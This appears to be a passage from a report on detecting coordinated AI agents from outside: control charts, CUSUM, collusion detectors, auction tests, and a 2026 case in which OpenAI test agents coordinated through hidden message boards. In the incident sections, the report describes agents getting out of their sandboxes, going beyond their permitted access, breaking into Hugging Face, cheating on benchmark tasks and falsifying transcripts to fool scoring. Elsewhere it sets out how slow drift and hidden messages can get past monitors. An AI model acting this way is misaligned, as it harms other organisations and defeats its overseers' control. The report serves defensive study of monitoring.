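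An agent whose answers stay the same stays in roughly the same place on the map. But every agent moves a little by chance, so the test checks whether a move is too large to be due to chance. It pools the agent's answers from both dates, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the distance between them, repeating this many times. If the real move is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, the test reports a change.

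In simulations, this test gave a false alarm in 5 to 10 per cent of cases instead of the intended 5. More repetitions would have fixed this but quadrupled the computation, so Bridgeford and Helm accepted the extra errors. Their test for whole groups needs much less computation and kept false alarms near 5 per cent.

The real test was the Covid-19 pandemic. Each agent drew on its member's posts up to the date of questioning, so its answers about public health should have shifted when the pandemic began. They did shift, and the largest shifts came in the next two years. Answers about general politics showed a weaker pattern that may be chance, and answers about sweets showed none. The method can therefore identify the right topic and period. However, answers on all three topics changed somewhat, so an alarm triggered by any change would go off constantly. The method also can't tell whether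 a new model, new data or a new tool caused the change.

The rounds were six months apart, so a change could go undetected for nearly six months. A monitor could run them much more often, since one round on one topic took about three hours on a single chip, but detection would still take hours at best.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A comparison of two dates treats every change as suspicious, but agents are supposed to change when they learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate ordinary change from trouble. They reduced the whole map at each moment to one number, which moves when the group as a whole changes, and tracked it with Shewhart's factory method, the control chart. Its limits are

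baseline mean ± k × baseline standard deviation

A larger k widens the limits. With k = 3, about one in 370 harmless checks sets off an alarm, if the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. A monitor that checked once a minute would get about four false alarms a day.

A fixed baseline comes from an early period and never changes, while a moving baseline comes from the most recent readings, here the last 200.

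The researchers compared them by simulating five agents that answered 50 questions. The right answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, like the answer to "What is the weather today?" Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon got only about 20 per cent of those ten questions right, so agents had to keep changing their answers to stay useful.

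With a fixed baseline, the readings drifted out of the allowed band and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only keeping up to date. The readings mostly stayed within the band when the baseline moved.

The researchers then made one agent hostile, so that it often gave a set phrase instead of a real answer. When the hostile behavior started abruptly, the moving-baseline chart raised the alarm. When it started gradually, the band moved with the readings and the chart rarely raised an alarm. In the gradual case, the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and ended lower than after the abrupt start.

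A moving baseline gets used to sudden changes too. Suppose the average reading jumps by four standard deviations and stays there. Readings from after the jump soon enter the baseline, where they raise the mean and widen the band. For k = 3 and a baseline of 200 readings that follow a bell curve, the chances are:

| Readings since the jump | Chance that the next one sets off an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
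| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.3% |

The chart will almost certainly detect this jump, but only in the first few readings. If staff dismiss those alarms, the chart soon stops raising new ones, even though the agents are still behaving in the new way.

A monitor that updates its baseline from recent behaviour will come to treat harmful behaviour as normal if that behaviour arrives slowly enough. If the baseline is fixed, the monitor will raise alarms when an agent's behaviour changes through legitimate learning. CUSUM involves the same choice because it also measures evidence against a baseline. Citigroup's London broker had a similar problem with the price limit it widened in March 2020.

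Helm and colleagues prove the weakness of moving baselines under several assumptions:

- Normal readings are independent of one another and always vary in the same way.
- The total effect on the group is proportional to the number of bad replies, up to a limit.
- Rare bad replies shift the monitored number only slightly at each step.
- There are enough hostile agents for their combined effect to be predictable.

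The first assumption does not hold even in their own simulation, where normal readings drift. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and catch every hostile agent, but nobody has proved this. The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that has only the agents' answers. But a monitor that could check those answers independently, for instance against the actual weather, would have a way to recognise honest learning.

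The weakness may matter more in large groups. In simulations that replaced the language models with a simple program, 100 hostile agents among 100,000 got their phrase into the memories of 57 per cent of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than it did without the hostile agents.

In these tests, the researchers also had an advantage over a live monitor because they drew each map from the complete record, including readings from after the moment they were judging. The agents also had to answer questions throughout, and Helm and colleagues say that a monitor who can only watch may detect far less.

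Frequent checking adds false alarms unless the test corrects for it. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common rolling comparison on streams of scores for AI-written text, with the error rate set at 5 per cent per check. The comparison raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent of those from another. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms in 3 per cent of unchanged streams and still caught 83 to 100 per cent of the real changes.

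### A detector at the edge of a service

A website usually has only its own log to work from, because strangers' agents will rarely agree to answer questions. Tavakkoli and colleagues tested detectors that had only such a log, using SwarmReconGuard, their simulation of clients that together map out a web service, in this case an imitation of a town's website. In each run, between 10 and 10,000 client identities sent the service three valid requests each. Seven of the traffic patterns were attacks and four were harmless, including a broad exploration and a bulk download. They ran each pattern ten times at each of four group sizes, for a total of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests.

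The detectors used only the requests and responses at the service's boundary. They had no information about the clients' instructions or which clients were working together. The researchers built them with two of the attack patterns, kept the other five for testing, and set the alarm thresholds on 299 separate streams of harmless traffic.

| Detector | Known attacks caught (of 80) | New attacks caught (of 200) | All attacks caught | False alarms (in 160 harmless runs) | Median delay |
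|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern comparison | 100% | 3% | 30.7% | 0 | 6.45 s |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 36.1% | 2 | 1.11 s |
| Combined CUSUM | 49% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 1 | 35.74 s |

The pattern comparison checks whether a stretch of traffic looks more like the known attacks or more like harmless use, so it misses any new attack that looks more like harmless use. CUSUM did better on new attacks because it adds up slight resemblances. It raised two false alarms, a rate of 1.25 per cent of harmless runs. At that rate, a service that judged its traffic in two-minute stretches would get about nine false alarms a day.

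The combined version adds up three signals: the pattern comparison, a score for systematic exploration, and a measure of how the clients divide the service among themselves. It worked far better against larger groups, catching 85.7 per cent of attacks by 10,000 identities and 31.4 per cent of those by 1,000, but it was useless against attacks by 10 or 100.

This also explains part of its long delay. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks it caught were in the largest runs, while more than a third of those CUSUM caught were in runs with only 100 identities, which sent 300 requests in all. The researchers don't report the delay for the largest runs separately. At the service's average speed, one of those runs lasted nearly two minutes, so an alarm after 36 seconds would come when the clients had already received almost a third of their answers.

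A simpler combined detector, which did not add up evidence over time, caught 8.2 per cent of attacks when it used the way clients divide up a service as a signal, and 28.9 per cent without that signal. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to spot group behaviour directly, because the way clients divide up a service should be the clearest sign that they are cooperating.

The false-alarm figures are less certain than they look. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarm in n independent harmless runs is

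(1 − r)ⁿ

If the true false-alarm rate were 2 per cent, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms in 160 harmless runs, so a clean record does not quite rule out a rate near 2 per cent. The combined version also had no false alarms at 10,000 identities, but in only 40 harmless runs, and a true rate of 7 per cent would give the same result about one time in 18. A service that judged 1,000 harmless stretches of traffic a day would average 20 false alarms a day at a rate of 2 per cent and 70 at 7 per cent.

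Real traffic is also more varied than traffic from four scripts on one imitation website. None of the clients was a language model, and the detectors received the start and end times of each run, which a live service would not have.

### Hidden collusion between companies' agents

Collusion is harder to detect when the agents belong to different companies and each action looks legitimate. Suppliers' agents in a procurement auction might agree on who wins each round through a convention about wording or timing. In August, Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposed a detector for such cases. It looks for signs of a hidden message without trying to decode it, and combines five kinds of evidence:

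- whether the agents' output predicts the results over repeated runs
- whether the results depend on which agent is which, compared with the same data after shuffling the identities
- unusual word frequencies
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and content of the agents' calls to outside tools

Nobody has yet measured how well this works. The figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders, labelled as such. Its mathematical limit does not depend on them. If a detector raises false alarms in a share α of harmless cases, then

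share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ε / 2)

where ε is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the records that harmless and colluding agents leave. This follows from the total variation limit on any outside observer. With α at 1 per cent and ε at 0.005, no detector can catch more than about 6 per cent of cases. Evidence from independent records adds up, so 100 of them would raise the ceiling to 51 per cent, but the collusion would have continued all that time.

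A simpler method is to have a language model read transcripts of the agents' conversations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet, which caught 11 of 20 colluding runs when given a few examples of the hidden code. Without examples, even strong Claude models could not separate colluding runs from harmless ones. An outsider will seldom have examples of a code that agents have only just adopted. Even with access to the agents' internals, a detector in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) caught only 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

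*Colosseum* (2026) measures how far a group of agents falls short of the best result it could have achieved, without looking for hidden codes. This requires the auditor to know what the group is meant to achieve, which is reasonable for one company's team of agents but not for competitors on a marketplace.

### Bids that look normal one at a time

Some collusion leaves no trace in any single company's record. Suppose two bidders in an auction each make offers spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the seller receives the higher one. On average, the seller gets 67 cents if they bid independently but only 50 cents if they always bid the same amount. Each bidder's own offers are spread the same way in both cases.

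*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a test of one bidder's history cannot detect collusion if whatever links the bids changes at random each round. Such a test flags a colluding bidder exactly as often as an honest one, however much data it has. A test that compares pairs of bidders can find the link.

However, agents' bids can be correlated even without an agreement between the agents. In one study, 20 language models, each given three different instructions, bid in simulated auctions. After the effect of all public information about each item was removed, bids from two agents on the same model still had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models. This small correlation comes from the shared model alone.

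Xu and colleagues then measured how alike bidders are in a real market, an auction on the Ethereum blockchain in which programs bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. The data covered 77,684 bids by 39 bidders over 24 days. Many bidders were so alike that a pairwise test limited to 5 per cent false alarms could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. More data did not lower this threshold, because the similarity was real and not a sampling error. A search for collusion would have first flagged five pairs whose bids were almost identical, with correlations up to 0.992, but each pair belonged to a single operator that was lawfully bidding under two names.

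Xu and colleagues estimate that five colluding bidders could take 4.6 to 10.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue without standing out from the others. They treated unexplained similarity as innocent, so any collusion already in the data would have raised the detection threshold. The bidding programs were also not language models. They conclude that a regulator would do better to count a market's independent operators than to try to prove collusion from bids.

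### Tests on real traffic

The nearest thing to a field test on deployed AI agents comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Posts about machine consciousness and a new religion made headlines, but people could also post through their agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish agents' own posts from those directed by people, using only the times of posts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an assistant program that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Regular posting therefore suggests an agent acting on its own, while irregular posting suggests a person's involvement.

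Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2. Li counted agents below 0.5 as acting on their own and those above 1 as under human influence. The method requires five posts, which take 16 hours to collect if an agent posts every four hours, and only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had that many. Of those agents, 15 per cent appeared to act on their own, 55 per cent appeared to be under human influence, and the rest were unclear.

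Nobody knows who prompted the posts, so the method has no measured false-alarm rate. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 88 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, and Li concludes that people came back first. But agents with regular timing were unusually common over the first few days, and Li contradicts the earlier conclusion by explaining that automatic agents came back first.

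Li's clearest finding is that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the total, almost all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated text would have missed them, but they stood out by volume and timing. The paper is dated a week after the flood of comments, and the accounts had stopped by then.

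False alarms are easier to measure if researchers add the dangerous behaviour themselves. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) mixed AI-written propaganda campaigns into a copy of the messages from 195 real channels on the messaging service Telegram. Their best detector compared the meaning of different channels' posts. When set to catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of the real channels for busy campaigns, but 16.6 per cent for a quiet one. The false alarms affected about 30 per cent of the channels in some political groups and none in another.

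The detector failed when AI agents also wrote the ordinary traffic. It flagged between 62 and 72 of 120 harmless channels, because the agents all ran on one model and reacted to the same news. By the detector's measure, their posts were about 40 times more alike than those of real channels. Posts from a mix of models would probably be less alike. But if agents produce a growing share of ordinary traffic, similarity will become a weaker sign of coordination, as it already is among Ethereum bidders.

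### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the monitor must see | False alarms | Delay | Unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of answers (Bridgeford and Helm) | Answers to repeated questions | 5–10% of tests | Up to six months between rounds | Flags any change, harmful or not |
| Control chart (Helm and colleagues) | Answers at every step | 0.27% of checks at k = 3, in theory | A few readings, if the change is sudden | With a moving baseline, can miss slow change |
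| CUSUM on requests (Tavakkoli and colleagues) | One service's log | 1.25% of runs | Median 1.11 s | Caught 20.5% of new attacks |
| Hidden-message detector (Ghanem) | Messages, timing and tool calls | Target of 0.1–1% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pairwise bids (Xu and colleagues) | Every bidder's bids | 5% of pairs, by design | Not measured | Confuses collusion with shared ownership |
| Post timing (Li) | Public timestamps | Unknown | 16 hours or more | Depends on agents keeping a schedule |
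| Similar meaning (Antonakaki and Ioannidis) | Text of all channels | 0.3–16.6% of channels | Not measured | Weak on quiet campaigns |

The false-alarm rates count different things, so the method with the lowest rate is not necessarily the best. The rates also depend on a detector's settings. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied teams of programs that learn by trial and error. One change of setting led to earlier detection, but also to many more alarms before anything had changed. Results from only the fastest setting, or only the one with the fewest false alarms, are therefore little help in judging whether a monitor could use the detector.

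The methods differ most in how they handle unfamiliar behaviour. Those that need no examples of danger, such as the map and the control chart, react to any change, and people must then work out whether it matters. Those that learn from examples raise fewer needless alarms but depend on new attacks resembling earlier ones. Tavakkoli and colleagues' pattern comparison had a perfect score on the two attacks they used to build it, but not when they tested it more widely.

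## Who noticed the coordinating OpenAI agents of 2026, and when?

In the spring and summer of 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents cooperated through channels the company had not intended. One group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other filled a nearly abandoned German wiki with messages. In both cases somebody noticed signs within about two weeks, but the agents continued for weeks afterwards.

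### Notes in a software store

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents shared a store of software packages, where they could get tools they needed. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store, asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using part of the store as a message board.

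Most of the dates come from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Days since first note | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 14 | A team sees an agent using the board | None on record |
| 27 June | 46 | A security tool reports a scan of the internal network | Staff trace it to the agents and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | 53–54 | The store fails under the agents' traffic | Staff rebuild it |
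| 19 July | 68 | The security tool reports unusual account activity | Staff stop the tests |
| 20 July | 69 | Stolen credentials match those taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |

The team that saw the board in May also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. In June, the responders were alerted only to a network scan, but they worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

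A week later the store failed. While restoring it, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the board existed or why it mattered. The repair therefore fixed the software but did not address the agents' behaviour. On 8 July agents set up a new board in the rebuilt store, in a form that a search for the old notes would probably have missed.

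The 68-day delay would be 90 days if counted from 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the store, although OpenAI does not describe that file as a message. Counted from the new board, the delay was 11 days.

### Seven hundred agents over a weekend

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the new board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of its first message.

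The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and some expected to find useful material at Hugging Face.

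On Saturday 11 July, at 04:38 UTC, the agents extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. At 16:07 they first ran commands there, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator access to several parts of the company's network.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records. This system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the case, says on the website of SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, that each of the agents' early probes was too minor to prompt a closer look. A later Hugging Face report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, describes thousands of weak signals across several systems, with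 the successful route hidden among thousands of failed attempts. CUSUM is meant for cases like this, where many pieces of weak evidence add up to strong evidence.

It is less clear how quickly the signals were connected. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of that later report, several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority and they were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts could be true if the system connected the signals late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that a signal went unanswered that weekend.

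The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after staff had cut network access and 46 hours after the first command. The alarm ended the break-in but came too late to prevent it. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face is the best example here of outside monitoring. Its staff recognised an autonomous agent system working through many short-lived sandboxes, even though they could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning. They could not tell which model the system used or who owned it.

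### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned an intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never detected that attack directly. It found the connection while investigating the intrusion on 20 July, seven days after the attack had ended.

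Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) picks out this reply as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Both companies had also found the same outside account in their investigations.

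OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible, but left many questions open. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report of 27 July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its announcement a day later. The warnings of May and June became widely known only with the August report, in which OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

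No independent body has checked OpenAI's account of who knew what. METR's researchers had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its own investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

### A wiki with two edits a year

The second group used DSE wiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) found about 18,000 posts there by agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were taking a timed test that required looking up facts on the web. Although they were allowed only to read websites, they used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around restrictions.

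| Date | Days since first successful post | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | 0 | Agents post lists of useful links |
| 2 June | 9 | A moderator removes posts as spam |
| 16 June | 23 | Posting surges and agents begin to address one another |
| 21 June | 28 | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | 29 | Posting stops |
| 26 June | 33 | Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visit |
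| 1–2 July | 38–39 | A last few posts appear |
| 4 September | 103 | Von Arx and colleagues publish their findings |

The moderator's reading was reasonable, since a list of links on an abandoned site looks like spam. After 16 June the posts were much harder to mistake for spam. Willison puts the number of edits in the following week at about 13,000, more than 300,000 times the wiki's usual rate, which would have set off almost any alarm based on edit counts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that the agents signed with 3,700 different names, so a reader could also have seen that the posts came from many agents, or at least many separate runs.

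The moderator kept deleting the agents' pages but had no control over the agents themselves. On 19 June, one agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

The names alone do not prove that the agents were OpenAI's. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, as do many other companies, but the source of the edits, the content of the posts and the visits from OpenAI's addresses together make a strong case.

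### What did OpenAI know about the wiki?

Von Arx and colleagues inferred from the wiki's records that OpenAI had discovered the board and probably intervened. In those records, the first visits from addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, almost all posting stopped a day later, and the larger group of visits came on 26 June.

The inference is plausible because the page visits and the end of the posting came so close together. But the posting could also have ended because the test had finished, and the visits don't show what the visitors understood or whom they told. The agents' reasoning and OpenAI's internal messages could settle the matter, but the researchers had neither.

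Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites a report by the news agency Reuters, in which sources inside OpenAI said the company had known about the wiki for weeks without making it public. This gives some support to the date of 21 June but does not confirm it, since 21 June was 75 days before the researchers published and "weeks" could mean a shorter time.

OpenAI's August report, published nine days before the wiki story, does not explicitly mention the wiki. In it, OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. According to Fortune (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether disclosure should be required.

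Von Arx and colleagues believe that the wiki agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI's staff found the wiki on 21 June, the company had come across two separate groups with improvised message boards by 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue. Whether the same people knew about both is unknown, but anyone who did would have had good reason to take the second board seriously.

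### Most of the time was lost after the first sign

Missing or weak signals explain only part of the delay. OpenAI had no alarm about the new board between 8 and 19 July, and none about its agents' activity at Hugging Face. But the May sighting came 46 days before the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and the June alert came 14 days before. Once staff decided to stop the tests, it took them hours, so either signal left ample time to stop the tests before the agents obtained the data.

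In July, people saw signs of the coordination but misinterpreted them. The staff who rebuilt the store blamed the outage on a software weakness, which was partly right, but did not connect it with what their colleagues had already seen. The wiki's moderator mistook the coordination for spam.

In June, by contrast, the responders correctly identified the board but judged that it did not justify stopping the test. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but a network scan may have seemed normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like an attack. The responders should also have weighed the harm from a pause against the harm from a break-in at another company. If a pause would have done far less harm, even a small probability of a break-in would have justified it.

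That judgement is easier in hindsight. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had correctly dismissed, which OpenAI has not published. If there were hundreds, pausing for each one would have stopped much of the company's research.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about where the fault lay. People at the financial firms Knight Capital and Citigroup also ignored correct warnings. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof, and now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

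Hugging Face could see the damage and act on it because the agents were on its own servers. It cut their access within two and a half days of the first data leak, without knowing whose agents they were. The wiki's moderator could also see the damage but could only clean it up.

### Safeguards that read the agents' reasoning

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. It had switched many of them off because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities. One of these safeguards uses a second model to review an agent's riskier actions before they happen. When OpenAI tried this safeguard on records from the incident, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

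These safeguards read an agent's reasoning or its planned actions, which neither Hugging Face nor the wiki's moderator could see. They are therefore not outside monitoring, and we can learn little from them about what an outsider could have detected.

The evidence for the reasoning monitor is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident and then judged it on that same incident, much as VPIN's creators presented their indicator after the flash crash. It has published no false-alarm rate for the monitor. The monitor would have given a day's warning, compared with 14 days from the June alert, so it would have helped only if staff had responded differently.

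Internal records can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, to try to fool the test's scoring system. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

### Cases nobody has found

Volunteers began searching other websites as soon as the wiki story appeared. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the first new find came within hours. Fortune (2026) reported traces on 12 more sites five days after the story. Agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics. A public log at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news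 page.

Thirty edits in three months would attract little attention, and the volunteers found them only because they already knew what to look for. DSE wiki keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered.

The known cases are a poor guide to how long detection usually takes. The delays of 68 and 103 days come from groups that grew large and left extensive records, and one of those groups damaged another company. Groups that stayed small or wrote to sites that keep no history may never be discovered. The known cases also leave out quick detections, because a company that finds a message board on its first day and shuts it down has little reason to announce it. Without both kinds of missing case, nobody can say what share of such groups is detected.

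## What would have to be added to outside observation?

Much of what makes outside monitoring work in markets is missing on the open web. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff could see that an autonomous agent system was at work on their servers, but could not tell whose it was. A trading exchange with the same problem could have looked up the code on an order and telephoned the firm that sent it.

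| What an exchange has | What an open network of agents has |
|---|---|
| One venue that records every order | Thousands of separate logs |
| One clock, or a sequence number on each trade | Many clocks that may disagree |
| A price that sums up the state of the market | No agreed measure |
| Registered members bound by common rules | Visitors who may not identify themselves |
| Legal power to halt everyone | Owners who can each block visitors to their own service |

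The clock is the easiest of these to supply. Ordinary internet time services keep computers' clocks within a fraction of a second of one another, which is accurate enough for harm that develops over hours, as it did with the agents on the German wiki. The rest is harder, and the main proposals are to give agents identities and keep shared records, to give someone the power to stop them, to measure their combined behaviour without revealing anyone's secrets, and to let inspectors look inside.

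### A name on every request

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, published in 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers and activity logs as ways to make agents easier to oversee. An identifier could state which company runs an agent, which model it uses and which task it is working on. It could work like this:

1. The company running the agent signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key, so that anyone can check the signature.
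2. The website checks the signature and stores the identifier with the request.
3. If something looks wrong, the website sends the identifier to the company, which finds the agent in its own log and can stop it.

With such identifiers, the moderator of the German wiki would have known on 2 June whom to contact, 20 days before the posting stopped. A complaint might then have reached someone at OpenAI who knew about the similar message board its staff had seen in May, though the identifiers would not have made the posts look more dangerous.

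Identifiers could also reduce false alarms by showing which agents run on the same model, so that a monitor does not count their shared reaction many times. A register of operators would have shown immediately that the most suspicious bidders in the Ethereum auction were single operators bidding under two names.

An identifier does not prove that an agent is doing what its user wants. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on 16 November that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He called for safeguards including technical limits on what agents can do and checks that the customer has consented to specific actions, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). But an agent that must ask before every payment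 saves its user little time.

Signing a request costs almost nothing, but storing and linking the records costs far more, as the US audit trail for share trading has shown. The records would also be more sensitive than trading records, because an agent's log can reveal what its user reads, buys and worries about. A company could protect users by giving the agent a different code name on each website, but then two websites could not tell that the same agent was active on both. Investigators could ask the company to match the names, but that would take time. Identifiers that give users more privacy make it harder to find a pattern spread over many sites.

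Chan and colleagues also discuss how identifiers could concentrate power. An issuer could refuse them to a competitor, and a few companies that already dominate AI could end up holding records of much of what people do online. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised a related problem in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on payments and trading by AI agents. AI firms and payment systems are each developing their own rules for how agents connect, which could split the market into "walled gardens".

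The most serious weakness of identifiers is that the agents a monitor most needs to identify may not carry one. Criminals can run freely available models themselves, and an agent that breaks out of a closed environment has no reason to sign its requests. Websites could restrict unsigned traffic, but that would also restrict people browsing without an agent unless they proved who they were.

### Central bankers consider a kill switch

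In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents then reacted the same way to the same trigger, they could worsen a market fall. She asked whether the financial system could "observe and contain" such behaviour, and whether it needed guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

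She presented this as a research question. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

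The warnings became more frequent in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Barr warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news the same way, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets more widely. He too said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. On 26 November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

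There is little evidence yet from real markets to support these warnings. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a major risk. But the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure is weak evidence of how many fear herding by trading agents.

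Existing circuit breakers stop AI agents along with everyone else once prices fall far enough. A kill switch would add something only if it acted earlier or stopped AI agents alone. Stopping AI agents alone requires knowing which orders come from them, and it could remove buyers and make a crash worse, as happened in May 2010 when share-trading firms paused their own trading.

### What could replace the price?

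Price works as the trigger for a market circuit breaker because everyone's trades affect it and a sudden fall is itself much of the damage. Outside financial markets, a monitor would need a different measure for each kind of harm.

| Setting | Possible trigger | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Booking system | Share of capacity in use | A break-in that needs few requests |
| Wiki or forum | Edits per hour, compared with normal | Thirty edits spread over three months |
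| Online shop | Prices, compared with normal | Sellers who were already colluding when the baseline began |
| Bank | Withdrawals per hour | Small withdrawals at many banks |

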